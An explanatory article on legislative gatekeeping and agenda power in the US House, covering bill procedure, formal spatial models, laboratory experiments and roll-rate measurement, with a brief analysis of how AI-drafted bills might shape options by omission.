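# Legislative gatekeeping and negative agenda power as precedents for AI-drafted legislation

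## How a bill can be blocked or shaped before anyone votes

Legislative gatekeeping is the control that some people in a legislature have over which proposals come to a vote. Most bills never get a vote. Those that do have usually gone through a committee, the offices of the majority party's leaders and a staff of drafting lawyers, and the wording may have changed at each stage. Much of the research on gatekeeping concerns the US Congress, where the rules are public and the votes are on record. Congressional staff now write some bills with AI systems, and gatekeeping is relevant to this practice because the first text of a bill limits the options members end up choosing between.

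The status quo is the policy that stays in force if no new bill passes. Negative agenda power is the ability to keep a proposal from reaching a vote, so that the status quo stands. Positive agenda power is the ability to bring a proposal of one's choice to a vote. The same people often hold both powers, but not always. A committee chair in the US House of Representatives can usually let a bill die but cannot single-handedly put one before the full chamber, known as the floor.

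### The path of a bill through the House

Suppose a member of the House wants to raise the fine for companies that fail to tell customers about a data breach. Anyone can put the idea into legal language, including the member's staff, a lobbyist or a federal agency. Members typically consult the Office of the Legislative Counsel, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025). The office's nonpartisan lawyers draft bills and amendments for members. They can rework every line of the data-breach bill, but they cannot stop it, because the member decides whether to introduce it.

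Members drop many drafts at this point. In *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*, Burke (2025) told a House appropriations subcommittee that his office prepared 30,494 bills during the 118th Congress (2023–2024), while members introduced 10,564. The office works in confidence, so outsiders cannot tell why members did not introduce the rest, or how many of them ended up inside larger bills. Burke also described a new "formatting only" track, which lets a client who brings finished text have the office lay it out correctly without a legal review. The wording of those bills comes entirely from whoever wrote them before they reached the office.

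Once the member introduces the bill, the Speaker, on the advice of the nonpartisan parliamentarian, refers it to every committee with jurisdiction over its provisions. Nobody changes the text at this step, but its provisions determine which committees receive the bill, and so which chairs can ignore it.

In committee, the chair decides which bills get a hearing or a markup, the meeting at which members vote on amendments. The committee receives far more bills than it could work through, so a chair can kill the data-breach bill by not scheduling it. A chair who likes the subject but not the bill can put a different draft before the markup. Committee members can then amend that draft or replace it with a substitute, and a majority of them must agree before the bill goes to the floor.

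The number of House bills falls most steeply in committee. Between January 3 and August 31, 2026, members introduced 3,265 House bills, House committees reported 323 and the House passed 291, according to the Congressional Record's *Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2026). These counts don't track a single set of bills, because some that committees reported in those months were introduced in 2025, and a bill can reach the floor without a committee report. The counts also don't separate bills that a chair blocked from bills that nobody, perhaps including the sponsor, ever pressed.

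A reported bill goes on a calendar, where it may sit until the Congress ends. Majority-party leaders choose which bills come off it. They can schedule a bill under suspension of the rules, a fast procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments but requires a two-thirds vote. If a bill cannot get two-thirds, they turn to the Rules Committee, on which the majority party holds nine seats to the minority's four. This committee writes a "special rule", a resolution that sets the terms of debate for one bill.

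Special rules vary widely in the amendments they permit. The House Rules Committee's *Special Rule Types* defines an open rule as one that permits any amendment that complies with the chamber's standing rules. A closed rule effectively bars amendments other than those the reporting committee proposed. A structured rule allows only the amendments on a list, which the Rules Committee usually settles before it hears members argue for their amendments. The Congressional Research Service's *Offering an Amendment on the House Floor Under a Structured Rule* (2026) found that structured and closed rules have been the usual forms in the past several Congresses, with open rules used occasionally.

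A special rule also sets the base text, which is the version of the bill that members will debate and amend (Oleszek 2024, *Special Rules in the House of Representatives*). It need not be the version the committee approved. The Congressional Research Service's *Post-Committee Adjustment in the Modern House* describes how this worked for a 2015 highway bill, H.R. 3763. After the Transportation Committee had finished with the bill, majority leaders and the Rules Committee produced a new version that cut $9 billion in funding for new construction and left out a provision letting federal officials oversee public transit systems that failed minimum safety standards. The special rule made this version the base text and allowed no separate vote on the changes. When a reporter asked the Transportation Committee's chairman about the changes, he referred the question to leadership, saying it was "their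 strategy."

In the same study, 44 of 82 such replacement texts, going back to 1999, altered what the committee had reported. These include small repairs as well as large rewrites, and some recorded deals that the committee chairs had negotiated. The figure still shows that the Rules Committee can change the text of bills as well as schedule them.

On the floor, the House votes on the special rule before it takes up the bill. A majority could reject the rule, and with it the leaders' terms, but almost never does. Members then vote on whatever amendments the rule allows, on a motion to send the bill back to committee (which only the minority party can offer), and on final passage. Floor amendments can still change a bill a great deal when leaders allow them. Burke gives the example of the 2025 defense authorization bill, which left committee at 1,008 pages. Members filed more than 1,387 amendments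 with the Rules Committee, the House agreed to 338, and the bill that passed ran to 1,484 pages. Congress takes up a defense authorization bill every year, and the House has lately allowed dozens of amendments to it. Our data-breach bill would probably get a handful at most. It would then go to the Senate, which has its own ways of stopping it.

### Gatekeeping rights and gatekeeping power

A chair who can block a bill by not acting on it sometimes gains nothing from that ability. *Gatekeeping* (Crombez, Groseclose and Krehbiel 2005), a study of formal models, treats gatekeeping as a procedural right, which is distinct from gatekeeping power. A gatekeeping right is a rule that lets someone decline to act on a proposal, which guarantees that the status quo remains. The right amounts to gatekeeping power only if it gives its holder a better outcome than they would have had without it.

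A gatekeeping right doesn't always give its holder power. Suppose current law sets the data-breach fine at $30 per customer. The floor median, the member in the middle when the chamber is ordered by policy preference, wants $60, and an open rule lets the floor amend any bill to that figure. A chair with a gatekeeping right wants $70. If she holds the bill back, the fine stays at $30. If she releases it, the fine becomes $60, which is closer to what she wants, so she releases it. The fine would have become $60 even if she had no gatekeeping right.

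A chair who wants $35, by contrast, prefers $30 to $60, so she holds the bill back and the law stays at $30. Current law lies in what theorists call the block-out zone, the range of existing policies that a gatekeeper would rather keep than open to the floor.

Even this second chair would do better with an ordinary veto, which she could use after the floor had acted. Knowing that she would reject $60, the floor could pass $39. She would accept, because $39 is $4 away from her preferred fine and $30 is $5 away, and the floor median would also prefer $39 to $30. Crombez and colleagues find more generally that replacing a gatekeeping right with a veto in the same hands can leave some people better off and nobody worse off. They then ask why any legislature would create a gatekeeping right. Their qualitative survey of governmental institutions suggests that such rights are rare or nonexistent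 in written rules.

The House fits that finding. A chair's inaction usually kills a bill, but no rule guarantees this. Party leaders can bring up a bill that no committee has reported, and a majority of members can force one out of committee with a discharge petition. A House chair's negative agenda power therefore depends partly on the majority's willingness to let the chair's decisions stand, and a study that assumes an absolute right to block bills will tend to overstate that power. The European Commission, which alone may propose most EU laws, is a harder case.

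### Blocking, offering and writing

Blocking a proposal, making a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and writing the text are three different powers. They are easy to confuse because the same people often exercise all of them at once, as the leaders did with the highway bill. The data-breach numbers help us tell them apart, if we assume that the median member's vote decides and that she prefers whichever fine is closer to $60.

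Someone who can only block bills can do no more than keep the fine at its current $30. With the power to bring a bill to the floor under a closed rule, which bars amendments, they could raise it to $85, even though the median member much prefers $60. She will accept any fine closer to $60 than $30 is, and she cannot amend the bill.

Someone who only writes the text can also put $85 in the draft, but under an open rule the floor changes it to $60. On these assumptions, the writer has no drafting power, which is the influence on policy that comes from writing the text, regardless of who decides on it.

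But these assumptions overstate what members on the floor can do. They require members to notice the number, understand what it does, have a better one in mind and be able to offer it without difficulty. A fine is easy to notice, but a bill of any length also contains definitions, exemptions and starting dates that few members will read. An amendment has to meet a deadline and get past the Rules Committee. Drafting power comes from these obstacles and grows with them. It can be stronger still under a closed rule, when members must accept or reject the draft as it stands, whoever wrote it.

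| Who | Block the bill | Make a take-it-or-leave-it offer | Write the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Only by not introducing it | No | Yes, at the start |
| Legislative counsel | No | No | Yes, at a member's request |
| Committee chair | Usually | Not alone | Yes, through the choice of markup draft |
| Majority leaders and Rules Committee | Usually | Yes, if the House adopts a closed rule | Yes, through the base text |

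### Options that never appear

A researcher who counts only votes will miss most of what this section has described. *Two Faces of Power* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1962) is the classic statement of this problem. It discusses studies of local communities, in which sociologists kept finding power in a few hands and political scientists kept finding it widely spread. Bachrach and Baratz argued that the political scientists saw only one face of power, the ability to win open decisions. The "second face of power" is the ability to confine decisions to safe issues, so that some questions never come up.

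The idea is hard to test because it concerns things that did not happen. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) objected that the idea lumps together issues that somebody covertly kept off the agenda and issues that a system's general bias kept off without anyone in particular acting.

Both possibilities arise with an AI drafter, a language-model system that produces or revises legislative text. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) reports that congressional staff already use Claude and ChatGPT to write bills. *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* (Moon, 2026), citing Politico, describes the House drafting office as swamped with error-riddled AI-written drafts. An omission is harder for a lawyer to notice than an error, because there is no faulty text to find.

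Suppose a staffer asks an AI drafter for a data-breach bill and gets back a competent text in which a federal agency collects the fines. The bill could instead have let customers sue. If the draft omits that option and the staffer does not think of it, no committee votes it down and no record shows it was missing. The operator, meaning whoever chose the system's model, instructions and source material, may have told the drafter to avoid lawsuits. Or agency fines may simply have been the most common pattern in the laws the model was trained on. The text would look the same in either case, but a rule requiring operators to disclose their instructions would reveal only the first.

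Human drafters also leave options out, and a sponsor who is unhappy with one draft can ask for another. An omission from a first draft does not guarantee that the status quo survives, so it is much weaker than a gatekeeping right. Whether it matters much depends on how often someone later in the process restores the missing option.

The remaining questions are which of the three powers an AI drafter or its operator holds (blocking, making a take-it-or-leave-it offer, or writing the text) and which checks would apply to that power. Legislatures designed most of their existing checks to counter people who block bills or forbid amendments. A discharge petition, for example, does not help a member who does not know an option is missing.

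## What models and laboratory tests say about gatekeepers

Formal models of gatekeeping usually represent policy as a point on a line. The line might be a scale from 0 to 100 for a fine, a budget or the strictness of a safety rule. In this example, the floor median wants 50 and the gatekeeper, a committee chair, wants 70. Each member prefers whichever outcome is closer to their own number, so a proposal that the median prefers also wins the votes of everyone on one side of her, which gives it a majority. Everyone also knows everyone else's number. This is rarely true in real legislatures, and some of the models below drop the assumption.

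### Blocking a bill and forcing it out

Suppose the chair can keep a bill off the floor but cannot stop the floor from amending a bill he releases. The floor will move any such bill to 50, which is 20 units from the 70 he wants. He will therefore block bills whenever the status quo is less than 20 units from 70, that is, between 50 and 90. If the status quo is 80, he will block a bill to change it, even though every member whose number is below 65 would rather have 50. He will release a bill to change a status quo of 40, because he prefers 50 to 40.

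Arthur Denzau and Robert Mackay analysed this choice in *Gatekeeping and Monopoly Power of Committees* (1983). The chair has to judge a bill by what the floor will turn it into. If he ignored amendments, he might release a bill at 70 to replace a status quo of 80 and end up with 50, which is twice as far from his goal as the status quo was.

The range from 50 to 90 is this chair's block-out zone. Its width is always twice the distance between the gatekeeper and the median. A chair who wants 55 can protect only policies between 50 and 60, and a chair who wants 50 cannot protect any.

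In Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins's party cartel model, the majority party is the gatekeeper. Its leaders keep bills off the floor when the likely result would displease most of their own members. If the chamber's median member wants 50 and the majority party's median member wants 60, the block-out zone, where leaders prevent votes on changing existing policy, runs from 50 to 70. The model predicts that a majority party will seldom lose on bills its leaders could have stopped. Researchers test this prediction with roll rates.

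Leaders still need chairs who will block the right bills. Kinnard and Patty's *Paved with Partisan Intentions* (2023) recounts Cox and McCubbins's argument that loyal members are more likely to get seats on the committees that control spending, taxes and floor procedure. In Kinnard and Patty's own model, a Speaker also values ability, such as a talent for raising money or holding a coalition together, and the ablest candidate may want different policies from the Speaker's. The job must also come with some freedom to act, or it isn't worth having.

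On our scale, suppose the party's median member wants 60 but its most capable chair wants 70. If the status quo is 80, the median member would let the bill go to the floor and accept 50, but the chair would block it. Leaders who appoint him therefore let him keep any existing policy between 70 and 90, against the wishes of most of their party.

The example so far assumes that the chair's decision to block is final, but in the House it is not. Suppose the median can force a bill out of committee, but doing so is as bad for her as a 10-unit move in policy away from 50, perhaps because it takes time, uses up favours and causes trouble with party leaders. She will do it only if the status quo is more than 10 units from 50. The chair's protected zone therefore shrinks from 50–90 to 50–60, and the chair can no longer protect the status quo of 80.

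The chair could protect his whole original zone if the burden of forcing a bill out were 40 units or more, and none of it if the burden were zero. In between, he may release a bill because he expects members to force it out anyway. The number of bills that members force out is therefore a poor measure of whether the procedure works. A low count could mean that the procedure is too burdensome for anyone to use, or that chairs release bills before members have to use it.

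### Offers that nobody can amend

If the gatekeeper can instead make the floor a take-it-or-leave-it offer and the status quo is 40, the median will accept anything from 40 to 60, so the gatekeeper offers 60 and gets it. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, built the standard model of this. They had local referendums in mind more than legislatures. A school superintendent or public-works department proposes a budget, and residents vote yes or no. Romer and Rosenthal call the proposer the "setter" and assume it wants the largest budget voters will approve.

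Such a setter does better when the status quo is worse. If a no vote would leave spending at 40, the setter gets 60. If it would leave spending at 20, the setter gets 80, and if it would leave nothing at all, 100. Romer and Rosenthal prove a general version of this. So long as the status quo is below what the median voter wants, raising it never raises the budget that voters approve. (Our gatekeeper wants 70 and would stop there, however frightened the voters were.)

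As a result, most voters can be better off when officials may levy some tax without asking them. The automatic tax raises the level of spending that follows a no vote, so voters lose less by rejecting a proposal. Romer and Rosenthal applied the same reasoning to a proposal then before Congress that would have required federal programs to be reauthorized at least every five years. Its supporters hoped to eliminate outdated programs, but if members are unwilling to let a program end, an expiry date strengthens whoever writes the renewal bill. A drafter can also add an expiry clause without attracting much attention, and the clause sets the status quo for the next round.

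The setter needs to know more than what the median voter wants, because the median voter is decisive only under some patterns of preference. Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge, the more voters will agree to spend on a new one. In their three-voter illustration, the budget is limited by one voter's consent, and which voter that is changes several times as the old bridge improves, because voters lose interest in a bigger project at different rates.

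Oregon's school budgets offered a way to test the model. A school district there could spend up to a legal limit without a vote but needed voters' approval each year to spend more. The limit depended on the district's 1916 spending, which nobody running a school in the 1970s could change, increased by 6 percent a year. By 1978, each dollar of the 1916 base had grown to about $37. Districts that had spent little in 1916 had low limits, and many had a limit of zero.

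The setter model predicts that districts with low limits will spend more today than otherwise similar districts with high limits, because their voters face a worse result if they reject the proposal. The limit should make no difference if competition among proposals always leads to what the median voter wants. Romer and Rosenthal's 1978 article sets out this prediction and describes a statistical test as still under development, so it gives a good reason to look at Oregon but doesn't estimate the setter's power there.

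The model allows one proposal and one vote. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) shows that a setter who can make further proposals may do much better. In this paper's model, the setter makes proposals in sequence, adapting each to the policy that earlier votes left in place. She cannot commit to future proposals, and the voters look ahead, but she still gets her favourite outcome whatever the initial policy was.

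In a simple example, three members share $100. The setter has $20, and members B and C have $40 each. With a single proposal, the setter could offer B $40, give C nothing and keep $60. Now suppose she has two proposals, and everyone expects her to make that deal with B if the first one fails. C would then get nothing, so he will support a first proposal that leaves him with a dollar or so at the end. The setter ends up with nearly all of the $100.

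This doesn't work on our single scale. Once policy reaches 60, no majority wants to go any higher, so the gatekeeper can't move it further. Ali and colleagues' result requires choices varied enough for the setter to keep finding new majorities. This happens when members divide money or when a policy has several dimensions, and most long bills fit that description.

A right to amend, by contrast, weakens the gatekeeper. Krehbiel, Meirowitz and Wiseman (2015) model a legislature in which the minority party may offer an amendment to the majority's proposal, and both parties' leaders can use resources to win votes. Suppose that neither leader uses resources and that the status quo is again 40. If the gatekeeper proposes 60, a minority leader who wants 30 can offer 41, which the median prefers to both 60 and 40. The gatekeeper therefore does best to propose 50, which no amendment can beat. A single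 rival proposal can remove the gatekeeper's advantage, provided that someone can write it and get a vote on it.

Voters in these models also know what policy will follow if they reject an offer. In Banks (1990), *Monopoly Agenda Control and Asymmetric Information*, only the setter knows this, so the offer gives voters information. Suppose the policy after a no vote might be either 40 or 20. If it is 40, the setter could get informed voters to accept 60, but he would like them to think it is 20, because then they would accept 70. If voters approved every offer of 70, the setter would have a reason to mislead them in this way, so they have a reason to reject some of those offers. Members who depend on a drafter to explain what current law does are in a similar position.

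### A second chance after the floor has voted

The order of moves can matter as much as who makes them. Suppose the status quo is again 80, but the chair has a veto after amendment instead of a right to block, as in the data-breach example. The floor passes 60, and the chair accepts it because 60 and 80 are equally far from 70 (assuming he accepts when indifferent). The median gains 20 units, and the chair loses nothing.

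Under a gatekeeping right, the chair and the median cannot reach this result. The median might promise to stop at 60 if the chair releases the bill, but once it is on the floor, nothing prevents her from going to 50. The chair knows this and keeps the bill. A veto can improve on a gatekeeping right, as Crombez and colleagues found, because it makes the median's promise believable.

The table shows the final policy under each arrangement. In the second column, the median can force a bill out but loses 10 units by doing so.

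| Status quo | Chair blocks, floor can amend | Same, but floor can force the bill out | Chair can veto after amendment | Chair makes an offer nobody can amend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| 65 | 65 | 50 | 65 | 65 |
| 80 | 80 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| 95 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 70 |

The chair does at least as well with an unamendable offer as with any other power. Blocking and vetoing give him the same result in every row and differ only in how the median voter fares.

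Shepsle and Weingast (1987), in *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power*, argued that congressional committees had such a late veto in practice. They wanted to explain why House majorities so often go along with committees they have the formal power to overrule. The usual answer was deference, meaning that members respect other committees' decisions so that others will respect the decisions of theirs. Shepsle and Weingast thought this described the behaviour without explaining it, because members often have good reasons to break such a bargain.

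Their explanation starts from the rule that both chambers must pass a bill in identical form. When the two versions differ, each chamber can send a delegation to a conference committee, which negotiates a single text that a majority of each delegation must sign. The House and Senate then vote on that text without amending it. If the delegates come from the committee that first handled the bill, that committee can kill a version it dislikes even after the floor has passed it, or move the text partway back towards its own position.

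Members on the floor will take this into account. Suppose the status quo is 80 and someone offers an amendment to move the bill from 60 to 55. The median member prefers 55, but she votes the amendment down because the committee would let the amended bill die in conference, leaving policy at 80. To an observer, she would seem to be deferring to the committee. An amendment from 70 to 65 would pass despite the committee's objections, because the committee prefers 65 to 80 and everyone knows it wouldn't carry out a threat to kill the bill.

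An opponent of the bill who is content with 80 might exploit this by proposing an amendment to 50, hoping that the median member cannot explain to her constituents why she voted against something they want. If she votes for the amendment, the committee kills the bill. Shepsle and Weingast also use the late veto to explain why forcing a bill out of committee seldom produces a law. The committee can still block the bill in conference.

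Shepsle and Weingast examined conferences from 1981 to 1983 to show that committees dominated them. On regular appropriations bills, only one conferee in three years came from outside the appropriations committees. On other legislation, outsiders made up less than 1 percent of House conferees and about 1 percent of Senate conferees. In a sample of 27 conferences on such legislation, members of the responsible subcommittee filled about 90 percent of the House seats and nearly 80 percent of the Senate seats.

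These figures show that committees had the opportunity to use a late veto, but they do not measure how often the prospect of one changed a vote on the floor, which matters most to the argument. Even then, as many as three-quarters of public laws avoided conference, although nearly all major bills went through it.

Keith Krehbiel replied in the same journal later that year that the late veto is weaker than it appears, because a House majority can get around it. Shepsle and Weingast's own description of the procedure includes several ways to do this. The House can accept the Senate's amendments, or the two chambers can exchange amendments until they agree. The Speaker has discretion over whom to appoint to a conference, and Shepsle and Weingast admit that no explicit rule requires choosing committee members. Congress also holds far fewer conferences now than in the early 1980s, so even if Shepsle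 and Weingast were right about that period, committees today get this second chance less often.

They also predicted that, with or without conferences, committees would be weak wherever people outside them settle the differences between two chambers. In Britain, ministers control the agenda in both houses and can choose policies that will pass both, so committees have little left to decide at the end.

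### What a chamber gains by letting committees block

None of this explains why a majority would want gatekeepers. One answer is that committees know things the floor does not, and their members will not bother to learn a subject if the floor can ignore their work.

Suppose a bill written to produce an outcome of 50 will actually produce either 40 or 60, with equal chances, and only a committee that studies the subject can find out which. If the committee doesn't study it, the floor passes the bill as written, and the outcome is 10 units from the median member's goal either way. It is either 30 or 10 units from the chair's goal, an average of 20.

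If the committee does the work and reports honestly, a floor that can amend the bill will correct the text and get 50. The chair is then certain to be 20 units from what he wants, which is no closer on average than if he had done no work. He also has a reason to lie. If the text will produce 60, he can say it will produce 40. The floor then raises the number by 10, and the result is the 70 he wanted. Members who suspect this will discount his report, which gives him even less reason to study the subject.

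The informational defence of committees is that restrictive rules make expertise worth acquiring. When a floor limits its own right to amend, the committee can move the result somewhat towards its own goal. If the final policy were 55, for instance, the median would be 5 units from her goal instead of 10, and the chair 15 units from his instead of 20. But the chair must not be able to move the policy much further towards his goal than that. A chair whose goal is close to the floor's has less to gain from misleading it, so the argument is stronger the closer a committee's views are to the chamber's.

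In an informational model of discharge, the power to block bills also leads committees to reveal more of what they know. A sensible chamber therefore makes it somewhat hard, but not impossible, to take a bill away from a committee. The 10-unit cost in the earlier example could then be worth accepting to keep committees informative.

The same rule affects committees differently. When a chair who wants 55 refuses to release a bill, the median can reasonably guess that something is wrong with it, because she and the chair agree about most policies. She learns almost nothing when a chair who wants 95 does the same. In the model, the floor discharges only committees that cannot credibly tell it anything. The rest keep effective gatekeeping power, though they have no absolute right to it.

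This defence would be hard to extend to an AI drafter. A committee member may need some influence over the result as a reward for learning the subject, but a language model will process the source material regardless of the policy that results. Its operator may still benefit from a slanted report, so the floor would face the same problem of trust without gaining as much from giving up its right to amend.

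### Agenda setters in the laboratory

Before Michael Levine and Charles Plott tried agenda control in a laboratory, they tried it on their own flying club, which had to choose a fleet of aircraft. They helped write the agenda for the club's meeting. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) reports that preliminary discussions had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred. Members held strong and conflicting opinions, and the club would meet only once and decide by majority vote.

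The club chose the fleet that Levine and Plott had designed the agenda to produce. Levine and Plott had no power to block anything, but they influenced the result through the sequence of questions, which determined the options that members compared at each step. A single meeting among acquaintances can't rule out other explanations, such as persuasion, so they then ran experiments with laboratory committees, where they could set how much each outcome was worth to each participant. The agenda influenced the choice in those experiments too.

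The order of votes also matters when members trade favours. In an experiment by Fischbacher and Schudy (2010), participants knew what every outcome was worth to everyone else, so the agenda setter had no private information to exploit. Agenda setters could still benefit by ordering the votes so that others had reason to return a favour. This worked best when voting was public, which is usually a safeguard, because participants could see who had kept a bargain.

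The take-it-or-leave-it model has done less well in the laboratory. In its best-known political application, the economist William Niskanen argued that a government bureau with control of the agenda could impose its favourite budget on a passive legislature, so long as legislators preferred that budget to the status quo. Eavey and Miller (1983), in *Bureaucratic Agenda Control*, tested this by giving one participant a monopoly on proposals to a voting group. The monopoly let that participant bargain with the voters, but not impose the outcome the theory predicted.

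An example on our scale suggests why. When the status quo is 40 and the gatekeeper offers 60, the median voter loses nothing by refusing, but the gatekeeper loses 20 units. The prediction depends entirely on the assumption that she will accept when she is indifferent. If he offers 55 instead, a refusal leaves her 5 units worse off and him 15. That offer is much safer for him, and even a slightly stubborn voter can push him towards it.

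Experiments in which participants divide a sum of money show a similar pattern. Proposers keep more than an equal share but less than the theory allows. One explanation is that people dislike unequal results and will give up some money to avoid them, so proposers either share that dislike or expect others to act on it. Another is that proposers cannot be sure how strong other voters think their bargaining positions are. A voter whom the proposer could easily replace is in a weak position, but if she believes it is strong, she will reject a small offer, so a cautious proposer will offer more.

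Proposers may also hold back because they want to keep their positions. Committee chairs and party leaders deal with the same colleagues repeatedly and need their support to stay in office. A chair who takes everything the rules allow on one bill may lose some of that support later. The single-vote model leaves out these repeated dealings, so it probably overstates how much most proposers take in an established legislature. An outside group that supplies only one bill has less reason to hold back.

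Eavey (1987), in *Bureaucratic Competition and Agenda Control*, used three-person committees to test whether a second proposer would remedy a monopoly, and found that duplicating a bureau's functions was not enough. The two proposers also need a reason to compete. A sponsor who asks two AI drafters for rival texts might have the same problem if both systems learned from the same laws or work under the same instructions, since the second draft could have the same omissions as the first.

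Most of these experiments varied control over the agenda but not knowledge. Altfeld and Miller (1984), in *Sources of Bureaucratic Influence*, varied both in the same committee setting, because older theories of bureaucracy traced officials' influence to their expertise and newer ones to their control over what comes to a vote. The distinction is also useful for drafting, because a drafter with no say over the agenda can still know more about the text than anyone voting on it.

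Gatekeepers also make deals with one another. Many models treat each committee's subject separately, which rules out trades between, for example, a farm policy chair and a transport chair. Eavey and Miller (1995), in *Subcommittee Agenda Control*, found that agenda setters in the laboratory did bargain across jurisdictions. A transport chair might then release a bill well inside his own block-out zone because the farm chair has promised him something in return. Anyone who looked only at transport policy would wrongly conclude that he had no gatekeeping power.

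## Voting records in the US Congress

Laboratory experimenters assign preferences to their participants, but researchers who study Congress have to infer members' preferences from their votes, and members vote only on the bills that reach them. Researchers usually measure negative agenda power in Congress by the roll rate, which is how often gatekeepers seem to have failed.

### How to compute a roll rate

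A party is rolled when a measure passes even though most of the party's members voted against it. A hypothetical House has 230 majority-party members and 205 minority-party members, all of whom vote on five bills.

| Bill | Majority party, yes–no | Minority party, yes–no | Result | Party rolled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 220–10 | 30–175 | Passes, 250–185 | Minority |
| B | 225–5 | 190–15 | Passes, 415–20 | Neither |
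| C | 100–130 | 150–55 | Passes, 250–185 | Majority |
| D | 200–30 | 10–195 | Fails, 210–225 | Neither |
| E | 215–15 | 60–145 | Passes, 275–160 | Minority |

The majority party is rolled on one vote in five, a roll rate of 20 percent. The minority party's rate is 40 percent. Most majority party members were also on the losing side of the vote on bill D, but that doesn't count as a roll because the bill failed.

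These rates depend heavily on which votes a researcher counts. If we leave out bill D, because nobody can be rolled on a bill that fails, they rise to 25 and 50 percent. If we keep bill D and add 15 bills that both parties supported, they fall to 5 and 10 percent. Most studies use votes on final passage, when the House decides whether to pass a bill as a whole. These studies miss fights over amendments, as well as bills that passed by voice vote, since nobody recorded who opposed them.

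### The majority party as a cartel

In *Setting the Agenda*, Cox and McCubbins (2005) argue that the majority party has controlled the House agenda since 1890, when Speaker Thomas Reed's new rules made it much harder for the minority to obstruct business. They compare the party to a law firm whose senior partners, such as the Speaker and the committee chairs, control which bills come up. In return for their posts, these members are expected not to use them to push through bills that most of the party opposes.

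Earlier accounts of party power focused on discipline, the ability of leaders to get members to vote against their own views or their constituents'. In Cox and McCubbins's account, leaders rarely need to do this, because members don't have to take a side on a bill that never reaches the floor. Keeping such bills off the floor protects the party's reputation with voters, which matters to the senior partners because they lose their posts if the party loses its majority.

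Cox and McCubbins expect the majority party to keep the agenda-setting posts whether or not its members agree. They expect it to give its senior partners more ways to block one another's bills when the party is divided, and more freedom to push their own bills when it is united.

The theory also assumes that leaders' decisions stand, because overruling them on the floor is usually not worth the effort. Its proponents consider the argument that a majority can always force a bill out of committee a useful theoretical benchmark but a poor description of the House.

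*Setting the Agenda* relies mainly on final-passage votes on House bills between 1877 and 1998. The majority party was almost never rolled on these votes, while the minority party was rolled far more often. The book also classifies bills by whether they would move policy towards or away from the majority party. According to a passage quoted in Wikisum, an archived set of graduate students' notes, over 80 percent of the bills that reached final passage in a typical Congress after Reed's rules took hold would have moved policy towards the majority party.

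There is less support for the idea that voters reward the majority party for avoiding rolls. The appendix to *Agenda Control and Electoral Success in the U.S. House* tests whether the majority party's candidates do worse in elections when their party has been rolled more often. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 of its statistical models came close to showing a significant effect of that kind. Leaders may still believe that rolls hurt them, and that belief could be enough to make them block bills.

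### Low roll rates without gatekeepers

Krehbiel (2007), in *Partisan Roll Rates in a Nonpartisan Legislature*, modeled what roll rates would be if parties had no influence. In his baseline model, members belong to parties in name only and vote on their own preferences, with some randomness. He concluded that roll rates overstate party influence in general and exaggerate the majority party's influence compared with the minority's. House data were consistent with his nonpartisan model.

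Part of the reason is arithmetic. If 60 percent of a very large chamber belonged to one party and 40 percent to the other, and every member voted by tossing a coin, the larger party would be rolled on about 22 percent of the bills that passed and the smaller party on about 28 percent. The larger party would do better only because it casts more of the votes.

Members' preferences can produce a much bigger gap. On the 0-to-100 scale used earlier, the floor median wants 50 and the majority party's median member wants 60. In this example, the minority party's median member wants 25, and 100 existing policies are spread evenly along the scale. Nobody blocks any bills, so the House votes on a separate bill to move each policy to 50.

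Most of the majority party votes against a bill only if the existing policy is between 50 and 70, so the party is rolled 20 times in 100. Most of the minority party votes against any bill that would raise a policy from below 50, so it is rolled 50 times in 100. The majority party's roll rate is less than half the minority's, even though the majority's leaders have no power.

If the majority's leaders block bills on everything in the block-out zone from 50 to 70, the House votes on 80 bills. The majority party is never rolled, and the minority party is rolled on 50 of the 80, or 62.5 percent. In this example, gatekeeping lowers the majority party's roll rate from 20 percent to zero.

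But existing policies are unlikely to be spread so evenly. Perhaps the majority party has just won an election that moved the floor median from 40 to 50. Many policies would still be at 40, where the last House left them, and changing those would please the majority party and roll the minority. If only two of the 100 policies lay between 50 and 70, the majority party's roll rate would be 2 percent without any gatekeeping. A researcher could not tell from that figure whether the rate was low because leaders had blocked bills or because there were few to block.

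Researchers can't use roll-call data to count the existing policies between 50 and 70, which would be the obvious way to tell the two explanations apart. They usually infer where a policy lies from how members divide when they vote on changing it, so if leaders block the vote, there is nothing to infer it from. The two explanations are therefore observationally equivalent, meaning that both can fit the same record of votes.

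The simplest version of the cartel model also cannot explain why the majority party is rolled more often in some Congresses than in others, because it predicts that the party will never be rolled. To explain the variation, the model would need to add something, such as leaders who make mistakes or bills that are too popular to hold back. A model in which forcing a bill out of committee is sometimes worth the trouble would also predict some rolls.

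### Tests that compare members, majorities and chambers

Comparing individual members is one way to distinguish the explanations. In the example without gatekeepers, a member who wants 40 and a member who wants 60 are both 10 units from the floor median, and each would lose on 20 of the 100 bills that passed. With gatekeeping by the majority party, the member at 40 loses on 20 of 80 bills and the member at 60 on none. A model based only on preferences predicts equal roll rates for members equally far from the median, while the cartel model predicts lower rates on the majority's side.

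Carson, Monroe and Robinson, in *Unpacking Agenda Control in Congress*, used the 1994 election to test whether agenda control protects moderates in the majority party. Republicans gained 52 House seats and took the majority for the first time in 40 years, so any such protection should have moved from moderate Democrats to moderate Republicans. They looked at votes on special rules and conference reports as well as final passage. They found that majority status did affect who was rolled, and that Republican leaders used their control much as Democratic leaders had before 1995, contrary to the common view that the new Republican majority was unusually aggressive.

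Carson and colleagues also stress that gatekeeping does not protect everyone in the majority party. A member who wants 90 would still lose on 30 of the 80 bills in our example, because party leaders favor moving policies between 70 and 100 down to 50. A low roll rate for the party can therefore hide many losses by its more extreme members.

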